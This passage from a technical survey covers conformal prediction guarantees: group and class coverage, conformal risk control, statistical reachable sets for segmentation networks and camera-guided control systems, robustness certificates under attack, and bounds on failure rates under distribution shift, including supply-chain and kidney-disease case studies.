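The input dimension matters here because such balls have a VC dimension of d + 1 in d dimensions, so they can pick out more arbitrary collections of examples as d grows. With n calibration examples and d at least 2n + 1, Barber and colleagues show that a method with this guarantee for all exchangeable data can again do no better than the crude solution. For photographs with 150,528 coordinates, this rules out any improvement with up to 75,263 calibration examples. When the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples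 in the smallest group, their method gives intervals close to the best of their kind. Comparing inputs by a few chosen features, such as age and blood pressure, is therefore much more promising than comparing whole images pixel by pixel.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the developer can list the important groups in advance, they can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration examples. The rank argument then applies within each group. In the road-sign example, night photographs would get a higher threshold and larger sets, while daytime photographs would get smaller sets.

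Using a separate threshold for each group leaves fewer examples to set each one, so coverage varies more. If 199 of the 999 calibration photographs were taken at night, the night threshold is the 180th smallest of their scores, and the standard deviation of night coverage is 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.95. Groups may also overlap, as age groups and hospitals do. Barber and colleagues then use the highest threshold among all sufficiently large groups that contain the input. This maintains the coverage guarantee for each of those groups but can make the intervals longer than necessary.

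The same approach can guarantee coverage for each class separately. This matters in medicine, where a classifier could reach 90% coverage overall while missing most cases of a rare disease. To decide whether to include a disease in the prediction set, the procedure compares its score only with the scores of calibration patients who had that disease. With ε = 0.1, it needs at least nine such patients to be able to exclude the disease. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images provide only 50 per class on average, so coverage for a typical class would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

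When the groups that matter are unknown, a second model can be used to find them. Zhou and colleagues train an "audit" model to predict whether the original classifier's answer is correct. Its output is a single number, the predicted reliability, however many dimensions the input has. They then choose several levels of predicted reliability, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and require the chosen coverage both for inputs above each level and for inputs below it. The sets have guaranteed coverage for groups defined by the audit model's predictions, but the guarantee for groups defined by the classifier's true reliability weakens as the audit model puts more inputs on the wrong side of a level. Coverage can still be poor for a group on which both models make wrong predictions.

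Other methods replace fixed groups with a softer requirement. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions one that requires coverage to equal the target on average under chosen weightings of the inputs. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) aims to limit an L^k norm, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values. In the road-sign example, the miss rates of 2% by day and 42% by night have an ordinary average of 10%, but the square root of their average square is 19%. Limiting the second figure would force the method to spread its misses more evenly, though it would not protect any particular group.

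### Bounding an expected loss

Counting each answer as either right or wrong is too crude when an answer can be partly right. A program that marks tumour pixels in a medical image will rarely find every one, but missing 2% of them is much less serious than missing half. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to bound the expected value of a loss such as the fraction of tumour pixels missed.

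The user chooses a setting λ that makes the answer more cautious as it increases, for example by marking more pixels. The loss must never exceed a known maximum B, and must never rise when λ increases. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The procedure uses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most ε. With n = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991.

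The proof resembles the rank argument. If the user already knew the loss on the new example, they could choose the smallest λ that brings the average loss over all n + 1 examples down to ε. This λ would not depend on the order of the examples, so exchangeability implies that the new example's expected loss would equal the expected average over all n + 1, which is at most ε. The formula counts the unknown loss as B, the worst possible value, so its λ is always at least as cautious. More caution never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

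If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary conformal threshold. If the losses are continuous and nonnegative and the examples are independent, the expected loss is also at least ε − 2B/(n + 1), so the procedure uses most of the allowed loss when n is large. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use some of the rest.

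Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it applies to the average over calibration sets. On MS COCO, a set of photographs that each show several kinds of object, the method missed an average of 9.96% of the object classes with 4,000 calibration images, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points.

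The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with λ. Otherwise, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user sets. The share of returned labels that are wrong violates this condition, because that share falls when a correct label is added and rises when a wrong one is added. One fix is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the answers far too cautious. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative that runs a statistical test on each candidate setting and keeps those that pass. This method works for any bounded loss, and its guarantee holds with a chosen confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

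The method also applies to losses unrelated to prediction sets. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses it in proxy certificates to limit how often a low-compute check approves an answer that an attacker has changed.

Severe failures can occur even when the expected loss is low. A program that misses 10% of every tumour has the same average loss as one that finds 90% of tumours completely and misses the rest entirely, although the second is much more dangerous. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the procedure to the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst tenth of patients, this is 10% for the first program and 100% for the second. The extension still requires that the losses be exchangeable and never rise with λ.

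## Conformal bounds used to verify networks and control systems

A conformal threshold usually bounds the gap between a network's prediction and the correct answer. It can also bound how far the network's output moves when its input changes, which is what a formal verifier calculates. This second use needs no labels, because the tester compares the network's outputs only with each other. Calibration examples are also easy to obtain, because the tester can draw them at random from the set of inputs under study.

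### A reachable set from random draws

The reachable set of a network contains every output that a given set of inputs can produce. A formal verifier encloses it by carrying bounds through the layers. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe a statistical replacement that only has to run the network:

1. Choose a distribution over the perturbed inputs and draw a first sample. For each output coordinate k, record the average value c_k and the largest deviation from it, w_k.
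2. Draw a calibration set of m new inputs, and give each output y the score max_k |y_k − c_k| / w_k.
3. Take the ℓ-th smallest score as the threshold q.
4. Return the box in which every coordinate k lies between c_k − q·w_k and c_k + q·w_k.

An output lies in the box exactly when its score is at most q, so the usual conformal argument about ranks applies. Because the score is a single number, the guarantee covers all coordinates at once and the tester doesn't have to divide the error probability among them.

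With m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, the box contains at least 99.9% of new outputs with 99.7% confidence (ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.003). It contains less than 99.9% only if at most one of the 8,000 draws has a score in the top 0.1% of the score distribution, although eight are expected on average.

The 99.9% is a probability under the distribution the tester chose. If the draws are uniform, it is a share of the perturbation set's volume, and the outputs from the remaining 0.1% can be anywhere. As with Gaussian noise, uniform draws in high dimensions barely move in any single direction. For an image with 2,073,600 coordinates and perturbations of Euclidean length up to r, a uniformly drawn perturbation has a standard deviation of r/1,440 in any fixed direction, so 8,000 draws will rarely reach beyond 0.3% of r in that direction. A network that fails whenever the perturbation exceeds 1% of r in one direction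 would almost certainly pass the test, although an attacker could easily make it fail.

### Networks that label every pixel

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "pedestrian". BiSeNet, which Hashemi and colleagues tested on street scenes, returns 12 class scores for each of 691,200 pixels, or about 8.3 million numbers. An exhaustive verifier has to bound all of them. On a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on BiSeNet and on two networks for medical images.

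The conformal box remains valid for any number of outputs, but it can be very loose. If darkening an image lowers many scores together, the box still includes combinations that never occur, in which some scores fall and others rise. An earlier version of the method therefore trained a small surrogate network, used NNV to calculate the surrogate's reachable set, and applied the conformal threshold only to the difference between the surrogate and the original network. This failed when many pixels could change, because NNV could not handle so many inputs.

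The 2025 version replaces the surrogate with a "clipping block". Hashemi and colleagues record up to 4,000 outputs and compress them to the few directions in which they vary most. They form the convex hull of the compressed outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For each new output, an optimization program finds a nearby point in the hull. They use the calibration set only to bound the remaining error, and they enlarge the hull by a box the size of that bound to get the reachable set. The method requires no surrogate training and works for perturbations of any shape.

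The program judges each pixel by finding the range of each class score over the reachable set. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score for its original label is above the highest for every other label. If the ranges overlap, its status is unknown. With the stated confidence, at least 99.9% of the random perturbations leave the labels of all the robust pixels unchanged.

| Images | Network and parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Coverage | Average time |
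|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | UNet, 14.8 million | 262,144 | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | UNet, 5.5 million | 92,416 | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes, CamVid | BiSeNet, 12.5 million | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes, Cityscapes | HRNetV2, 65.9 million | 6,291,456 | 2,490,368 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The Cityscapes test used the plain box and only 921 calibration draws. In all four cases, the time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation.

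Hashemi and colleagues checked how tight the guaranteed ranges were on one CamVid image, in which about 41,000 bright pixels could darken. Across a million fresh draws, the observed score ranges were 53% as wide as the guaranteed ones. Only about three outputs in a million fell outside the guaranteed ranges, although the guarantee allows one in a thousand.

That miss rate is much lower than the rate expected from calibration alone, which is about one new output in 4,000. The likely cause is the final step, which replaces the enlarged hull with a separate range for each score and so discards information about which scores move together. In a test on a network with only two outputs, 12 draws in a million fell outside the enlarged hull itself, close to the theoretical value of 15.

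If the tester only needs to check labels, a simpler test would give the same kind of guarantee. The tester could select pixels whose labels look stable in one sample, then count how many draws in a new sample change any of those labels. A reachable set is more useful when the tester also wants to check other properties of the scores later.

#### Why the comparison with smoothing flatters the box

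Researchers have also applied randomized smoothing to segmentation. On Cityscapes, with noise of σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.82, two smoothing methods left 39% and 28% of pixels uncertified, while the conformal box left 0.08%.

The two figures describe different guarantees. A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, though only for the smoothed network, while the box covers 99% of the volume within that radius, almost all of which is harmless noise. A uniformly drawn perturbation of length 0.82, spread over 6.3 million coordinates, changes a typical coordinate by about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a tenth of one grey level. Few networks would change many labels because of such small changes. This also explains why the uncertified share rose only from 0.064% to 0.076% as the radius grew almost fivefold.

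Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes uniform perturbations. They suggest extending it with robust conformal prediction, which tolerates a limited change in the distribution, but an attacker who always submits the worst input changes the distribution completely.

### Systems that steer by camera

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) applies the same idea to systems whose state changes over time, assuming that engineers have a simulator but no usable equations. The method trains small networks to predict each later state from the starting state, calculates the networks' reachable sets with NNV, and enlarges these sets by a conformal bound on the prediction errors jointly across all time steps. The resulting sets had 99.99% coverage for a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, using 20,000 calibration runs, and 95% coverage for a car powertrain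 with 27 variables over 4,000 time steps, using 10,000 runs.

Engineers often know a system's equations of motion but cannot model its camera. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. A perception network estimates the system's position from each image, and a small controller acts on that estimate. Conformal prediction bounds the estimate's error. A formal verifier then analyses the controller and the equations of motion, which involve only a few variables, without having to analyse pixels.

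The statistical step scores each recorded run by its largest perception error. It scores whole runs because they are independent, whereas consecutive images are too closely related to count as separate examples. These scores give a threshold b such that, with probability at least 95%, every error in a new run lies between −b and b. The formal step calculates the set of all states the system can reach if the error at each moment can take any value in that range. A new run can leave this set only if some error falls outside the range, so it stays inside the set with probability at least 95%.

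#### Different bounds for different places

A single bound b has to cover the worst images anywhere, which makes the reachable sets needlessly large. Earlier researchers let the bound vary with time, while Waite and colleagues let it vary with the system's state, since perception may be poor at high speed or in a particular place. They divide the possible states into M regions and calibrate a separate bound for each. Each bound may fail in at most 5%/M of runs, so the failure rates add up to at most 5%.

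An optimization program sets the boundaries, prioritizing tight bounds in regions the system visits often and early, because early errors have more time to grow. Extra regions fit the errors more closely, but each needs a stricter threshold. They also slow the verifier, which has to follow several branches whenever a reachable set crosses a boundary.

The researchers tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth to climb a hill. The perception network took blurred grey images of 400 by 600 pixels as input. They recorded 4,000 runs, half for calibration and half for testing, and verified 90 time steps. With one bound for the whole track, the widest reachable set was 0.939 units, more than half the track's length of 1.8. Dividing the track into seven regions, each with its own bound, reduced this to 0.115, compared with 0.225 for bounds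 that varied with time.

In a longer study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the same group (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tuned the time-based method on more runs, which cut its widest set to 0.177. This reduces the advantage of using seven regions from a half to about a third. The seven-region method also took more than five times as much computation, 256 hours compared with 48. On the test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time with seven regions and 94.2% with the time-based method.

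The gain almost disappeared on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that senses corridor walls with laser beams. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based result. The guaranteed distance from the walls rose from 20.0 to 21.0 centimetres. Perception errors were concentrated near a corner. The car probably reaches that corner at about the same time in every run, so bounds that vary with time can capture most of this pattern.

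#### What the formal step adds

If all 2,000 calibration runs ended safely, the zero-failure test would bound the accident rate at about 0.35% with 99.9% confidence. This bound is far stronger than the mixed method's 5% and requires no formal verification. However, the mixed method's result holds for every starting position in the set and every sequence of perception errors, including adversarial ones, as long as the errors stay within their bounds. Engineers can also check a new safety requirement against the same reachable sets without collecting more runs.

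The probability still depends on how the runs were collected. Waite and colleagues used images with the same blur for calibration and testing, and the same controller throughout, so a different lens or controller would require new data. They also gave the controller the car's exact velocity, because a single image does not show it. To compare set sizes, they verified only the middle fifth of the range of starting positions used in the recorded runs. The 95% is an average over the whole range, so if all the failures came from the middle fifth, the success rate there could be as low as 75%.

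### Conformal guarantees under attack

An attacker who alters an input breaks the conformal guarantee, because the altered input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Smoothing can repair this if the developer adds Gaussian noise to every calibration input and every new one. Suppose that a prediction set computed from a noisy copy of an image misses the correct label with probability a. By the same half-space argument that gives a smoothing certificate, a perturbation of length r can raise this probability to at most

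Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/σ).

This function is concave in a (it curves downwards), so applying it to the average miss rate also gives a valid bound on the average miss rate after an attack. A developer who wants a miss rate of at most ε under attack can therefore calibrate to the lower rate Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) − r/σ). For 90% coverage against perturbations of length 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the developer would calibrate to about 96% coverage, which makes the prediction sets on ordinary images larger.

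#### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies this correction to the computation required for smoothing. Its proxy certificate runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a label that an attacker has changed.

The developer cannot observe attacks in advance, but no perturbation within the radius can change the label of an image with a valid smoothing certificate. False approvals can therefore come only from images that lack a certificate. The developer runs the full smoothing procedure on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images and counts those that fail it but pass the proxy. For a tolerated rate of ε = 5%, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the correction for attacks lowers the permitted rate to 2.7%. With 500 calibration images,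 the developer chooses the lowest λ at which at most 12 uncertified images pass the proxy.

On ImageNet, the proxy approved 56.1% of images with one pass through the network, while smoothing certified 70.1% with 1,950 passes. Both methods also need 50 passes to choose the label by vote, so the proxy reduces the total from 2,000 to 51. The proxy approved 2.3% of images that smoothing could not certify, well within the limit. A fallback version runs the full procedure on images that the proxy rejects. It uses an average of 829 passes and certifies 72.4% of images, which is the 70.1% from smoothing plus the 2.3% that only the proxy approved.

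The advantage shrinks quickly as the radius grows. The second column of the table follows from the correction formula.

| Radius | Permitted rate in calibration | Approved with one pass | Certified with 1,950 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 46.3% | 64.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 29.0% | 54.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | – | 45.5% |

At a radius of 0.75, the permitted rate is so low that calibration would need about 1,200 images, but the researchers used at most 500. A variant that runs the network 20,000 times on each calibration image partly avoids this problem. With a larger network, the variant approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75, while smoothing certified 59.8%.

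The saving comes from giving up a guarantee for each input. The proxy's 5% limit on false approvals is an average over images, calibration sets and random noise, and it is a share of all images, including those the proxy doesn't approve. Since the proxy approves only 56% of images, the limit would allow almost 9% of its approvals to be false.

These errors may be concentrated in one class, and the researchers found that the error rate for a single class can exceed 5%. The theorem holds even if an attacker alters each image in the worst possible way, but not if the attacker chooses which images arrive. An attacker who can pick a vulnerable image, or submit the same altered image repeatedly until a favourable noise sample gets it approved, can succeed far more than 5% of the time. The method therefore suits large-scale audits, or a first check before a full certificate, better than decisions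 where a single false approval could do serious harm.

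## How far a failure rate can move when deployed inputs differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the input distribution a guarantee assumed and the one that deployed inputs follow. A new camera, a change of season, a move to another hospital or an attacker who chooses the images can each cause one. Although the network itself is unchanged, its failure rate can rise sharply if the new distribution puts more probability on inputs where it fails.

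### Two bounds that hold for any network

Let P be the assumed input distribution, Q the one in deployment, and A the set of inputs on which the network fails. The tester has bounded P(A), but the user cares about Q(A), the failure rate in deployment.

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Failure is one such event, so

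Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV.

The other bound uses the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is under Q than under P. If this ratio never exceeds r, each part of A becomes at most r times as likely, so

Q(A) ≤ r · P(A).

Suppose a tester has certified a failure rate of at most 10^−6 under the test distribution P. If the deployed distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.01 from P, the failure rate could rise to 0.010001, about ten thousand times the certified rate. If the density ratio is instead bounded by 1,000, the failure rate could rise to 10^−3. Both bounds hold whenever the certified bound holds, so the error chance δ does not change.

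Neither bound can be tightened in general. If 99% of deployed inputs follow P and the other 1% all come from A, the total variation distance is almost exactly 0.01 and the network fails slightly more than 1% of the time. For the density ratio, suppose one test photograph in a thousand showed snow and the company then sells its cars only where snow is permanent. The ratio is 1,000 for snowy photographs, and the failure rate reaches 10^−3 if all the failures happened in snow. The total variation distance in this example is 0.999, so the first bound allows almost any failure rate, while the second still limits it to 10^−3.

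The second bound is useless if deployment includes inputs that P never produces, such as a new kind of road sign, because the ratio is then infinite. Combining the two bounds is more practical. If the ratio exceeds r on at most a share η of deployed inputs, then Q(A) ≤ r · P(A) + η. With r = 10 and η = 10^−5, a certified failure rate of 10^−6 becomes at most 2 × 10^−5 in deployment. But by the zero-failure formula, confirming this η with δ = 0.001 takes about 690,000 deployed inputs, even if the tester can recognize every input whose ratio exceeds r.

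### What dimension does

In high dimensions, two distributions can differ almost completely even though no single coordinate has changed noticeably. Suppose the inputs have 150,528 independent standard normal coordinates, and deployment raises each one by 0.01. If one standard deviation is a quarter of an image's brightness range, the increase is less than one grey level.

The total shift has Euclidean length 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.88. Two Gaussian clouds whose centres are t standard deviations apart have total variation distance 2Φ(t/2) − 1, which is about 0.95 here. An observer could tell which distribution a single image came from with 97% accuracy. The observer would need only the average of the image's coordinates, because averaging removes almost all the noise and leaves the shift unchanged.

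This shift can raise the failure rate from 10^−6 to about 0.19. The worst set A with probability 10^−6 is a half-space whose boundary lies 4.75 standard deviations from the centre, in the direction of the shift. The shift moves the centre 3.88 standard deviations towards that boundary, so the failure rate becomes Φ(−4.75 + 3.88) ≈ 0.19. The table gives results for inputs with fewer coordinates, using the same original failure rate and the same shift of 0.01 in every coordinate.

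| Input | Coordinates | Total shift | Total variation distance | Highest failure rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sensors | 5 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 1.1 × 10^−6 |
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3.8 × 10^−6 |
| Small colour photograph | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |
| Full-size photograph | 150,528 | 3.88 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Cohen and colleagues use this half-space calculation to derive the certified radius. A smoothed prediction is safe until the worst-case share of wrong votes reaches one half, but a failure rate that starts at 10^−6 can become unacceptable long before it reaches one half.

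A real network's failure rate may be far below the worst case. If the boundary of the failure region faces a random direction, only about 0.01 of the total shift typically points towards it, and the failure rate rises to about 1.05 × 10^−6. If the boundary lies directly opposite the shift, the rate falls to about 3 × 10^−18. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the shift alone whether the network has become far more dangerous or far safer.

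The calculation also assumes that coordinates are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Suppose each image also has its own brightness, a random offset with standard deviation 1 that is added to all its coordinates. Adding 0.01 to every coordinate is then a negligible change in brightness, so the total variation distance falls from 0.95 to 0.004, and a failure rate of 10^−6 can rise only to about 1.05 × 10^−6. High dimension is therefore most dangerous when the shift follows a pattern that rarely appeared in the original inputs, such as a faint stripe from a faulty sensor.

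### Certificates for average accuracy

Several researchers have turned bounds of this kind into certificates for a network's accuracy. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. The quantity 1 − H² is the overlap of the two distributions, the integral of √(P(x)Q(x)). If the error rate under P is p and H² is at most 1 − √p, a compact form of their bound on the error rate under Q is

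sin²( arcsin √p + arccos(1 − H²) ).

If a network's error rate is 5% and the distribution of deployed inputs is at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 from the original, the error rate in deployment is at most 12.9%. For a failure rate of 10^−6 and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 2.3 × 10^−4.

The method needs only the network's results on a sample from P, so it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues used it to compute bounds for a large ImageNet classifier at 99% confidence. In a smaller test, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label, then swapped the colours of some digits. If a tenth of the digits have swapped colours, the distance is 0.23 and the bound on the error rate is 10%, which is the true error rate if the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong.

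Like total variation, though, the Hellinger distance can grow large in high dimensions. In the example with 150,528 independent coordinates it is 0.92, and the bound allows a failure rate of up to 98%. The user must also know the distance, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from data as largely an open problem.

#### Measuring how far inputs move

Total variation and Hellinger distances compare how likely each exact input is, regardless of how similar different inputs are. If every deployed photograph differs at least slightly from every test photograph, both distances equal 1, however small the differences. The Wasserstein distance does depend on similarity, because it is the smallest average distance inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

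Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, use it to certify accuracy. Their system adds random noise to each input and runs the network once, without taking a vote. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the proof has three steps:

1. Pair each original input with a shifted input that has the same label, so that the average distance within pairs is at most w, the Wasserstein distance.
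2. For a pair at distance t, the noisy versions have a total variation distance of 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1. The chance of a correct answer can therefore differ by at most this amount.
3. This function curves downwards as t grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

The accuracy after the shift is therefore at least

accuracy before the shift − (2Φ(w/2σ) − 1).

With σ = 0.5 and w = 0.25, the loss is at most 20 percentage points.

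The developer can choose how to measure distance, and some choices remove the dependence on dimension. To certify against colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values of an image by 2 raised to three chosen powers, then rescale the image so that its largest value is 1. The distance is the Euclidean norm of the three powers, however many pixels the image has. Doubling the red in every photograph would be an enormous shift if measured pixel by pixel, but here it is a shift of 1, which lowers accuracy by at most 20 points if σ = 2.

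The experiments covered colour, hue, brightness and saturation shifts on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Calculating a certificate from 100,000 samples with 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. The certified accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's measured accuracy on shifted images. Noise that keeps a single colour channel, chosen at random, gave even better results. After rescaling, that channel is the same however strongly a colour shift has brightened it, so the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

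The theorem also covers attacks, because the Wasserstein distance between clean and attacked images is at most the average size of the perturbations. It applies even if an attacker leaves hard-to-attack images alone and makes larger changes to vulnerable ones, which a smoothing certificate with a fixed radius does not allow for. However, the Wasserstein certificate covers only overall accuracy, not the stability of any individual prediction.

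Kumar and colleagues also applied the theorem in reverse, to "unlearnable" data. These are images altered slightly so that a network trained on them does well on similar altered images but badly on clean ones. If the alterations are small, a network that adds enough noise must have similar accuracy on altered and clean images, so this poisoning cannot fully succeed. However, the noise greatly reduced overall accuracy.

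#### What the Wasserstein certificate leaves out

The certificate is much less useful for rare failures, because the average distance can be small even when a few inputs move far. If w = 0.01σ, one input in 500 can move by 5σ while the rest stay put. In the worst case, this raises the failure rate among the moved inputs from 10^−6 to about 60%, and the overall rate to about 0.0012. The formula gives a limit of about 0.004, but even the tightest valid limit would be at least 0.0012, far above one in a million.

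The pairs must also have matching labels. If a disease is rarer at a new hospital than at the old one, some patients cannot be paired with someone who has the same diagnosis, so the distance is infinite. Similarly, colour distances are finite only if the deployed images are recoloured versions of images from the original distribution. In the first version of *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that such fixed distances may not suit more complicated changes, and leave weather, facial expressions and user preferences to future work.

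Another family of certificates multiplies the Wasserstein distance by a Lipschitz constant for the network's loss. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose getting this constant from a formal verifier. They assume only that each input's label probabilities stay the same, but their proof needs a stronger assumption. A network that always answers "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so their formula implies that no shift can increase its error. But if half the original photographs show cats and all the deployed ones show dogs, its error rises from 50% to 100%. The bound is valid if each original input is matched to a deployed input with the same label, as in the pairs of Kumar and colleagues. Even then, the constant for a deep network is often too large to be useful.

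All these certificates need a limit on the size of the shift. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, a 2023 paper on models that should treat similar people similarly, obtains one from data. In its example, a developer has data only from California and wants the guarantee to hold in other American states. The Wasserstein distances between the states' data reached 0.15 for one prediction task and 0.4 for another, and the certified limits at those distances were valid and reasonably tight. A developer who really had data only from California could not have measured the distances and would have had to rely on expert judgement.

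*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) considers a model that serves many clients, each with its own data, and bounds how the model's performance varies across clients when the population of clients changes. The researchers tested the bounds on new clients that they created by applying simple mathematical transformations to existing data. The bounds held, but real shifts may be less regular.

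### Two cases in which coverage collapsed

The same additive bound holds for conformal prediction. If the calibration examples are independent draws from P and the new example comes from Q, the miss rate rises by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance need only be measured between the distributions of the correct label's conformal score under P and Q. The score is a single number, so a shift that looks very large in input space may have little effect on coverage. Two studies from 2026 show how much this effect can vary.

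#### Eight supply-chain tasks after the start of COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested eight classifiers on a company-style database of sales orders. Each classifier predicted one detail of an order, such as its payment terms or the plant that would supply it. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020 and calibrated them for 90% coverage on half of the records from February to July 2020. The table compares coverage on the other half with coverage on records from after July 2020, averaged over 50 training runs with different random seeds.

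| Predicted detail | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July | Coverage after July | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
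| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Standard tests detected a strong shift in all eight tasks. A classifier that Lee trained to tell old records from new ones was right more than 99.9% of the time in each task, so the total variation distance between the old and new inputs was close to 1. Under the general bound, coverage could therefore have fallen to zero in every task, but in one task it barely fell. The size of the detected shift was almost uncorrelated with the loss of coverage.

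The features a classifier relied on mattered more. The classifiers that failed worst depended heavily on a document number, which is different for every transaction. The sales-office classifier relied partly on the sales organization, and many organizations appeared both before and after the shift. Document numbers cannot be the whole explanation, however, because they are new in every period, and no task lost more than 2 points when Lee repeated the experiment with data from 2018 and 2019, though the training period was also shorter.

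Lee estimated the share of each classifier's decisions attributable to its most important feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The share is a promising warning sign because a developer can calculate it before deployment, but eight tasks are few, and the correlation was much weaker for neural networks (0.43). The classifiers in the table are combinations of many small decision trees, not neural networks.

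In the three worst tasks, the classifiers became more confident as their coverage collapsed, so an operator watching for rising uncertainty would have had no warning. Coverage also varied with the random seed. For the shipping point, average coverage after July was 72.7%, but the median run covered 89.9%, because a few runs failed badly while most were fine. A developer who trains only one classifier could easily miss this risk.

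#### Kidney disease in two hospitals

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five kinds of classifier to recognize chronic kidney disease. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, with 60 used for calibration and 61 for testing. Coverage on the test patients was between 80% and 98%, against a target of 90%. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the same classifiers' coverage fell to between 20.6% and 24.7%.

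The two groups differed in several ways. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of the Boston patients. Seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The Boston diagnoses came from a formula based on a blood test, and the Indian records may have used a different definition.

The density-ratio bound shows that the difference in prevalence alone cannot explain the collapse in coverage. If only the prevalence had changed, healthy patients would have become about twice as common (76.3% instead of 37.5%) and sick patients less common. A 10% miss rate could then have risen to about 20% at most, leaving coverage near 80% or above. Most of the loss must come from differences among patients with the same diagnosis, including the missing features.

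Logistic regression, one of the five classifiers, returned exactly one label for each of the 97 patients in Boston, and that label was correct for 23 of them. Exactly 23 of the patients had kidney disease, so the simplest explanation is that the classifier diagnosed it in everyone.

Eniolade describes the comparison as a stress test rather than an estimate of how the classifiers would perform in practice. The Boston records are a small public sample for software development, and none of the classifiers was a neural network. The study is good evidence that a conformal guarantee can fail almost completely on a different population, but it is not evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

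### How much each method depends on the input distribution

A smoothing certificate for one input does not depend on the input distribution, because its only randomness is the noise that the developer adds. After any shift in that distribution, the smoothed classifier still gives the same answer throughout the certified radius, and the error chance δ remains correct.

A shift in the inputs can make the certified answer wrong. It can also make the base classifier less consistent on noisy copies of an input, which leads to smaller radii and more abstentions. Certified accuracy can therefore fall even though each certificate remains as reliable as before. Methods that use a calibration set to predict or approve certificates do not guarantee this reliability under a shift.

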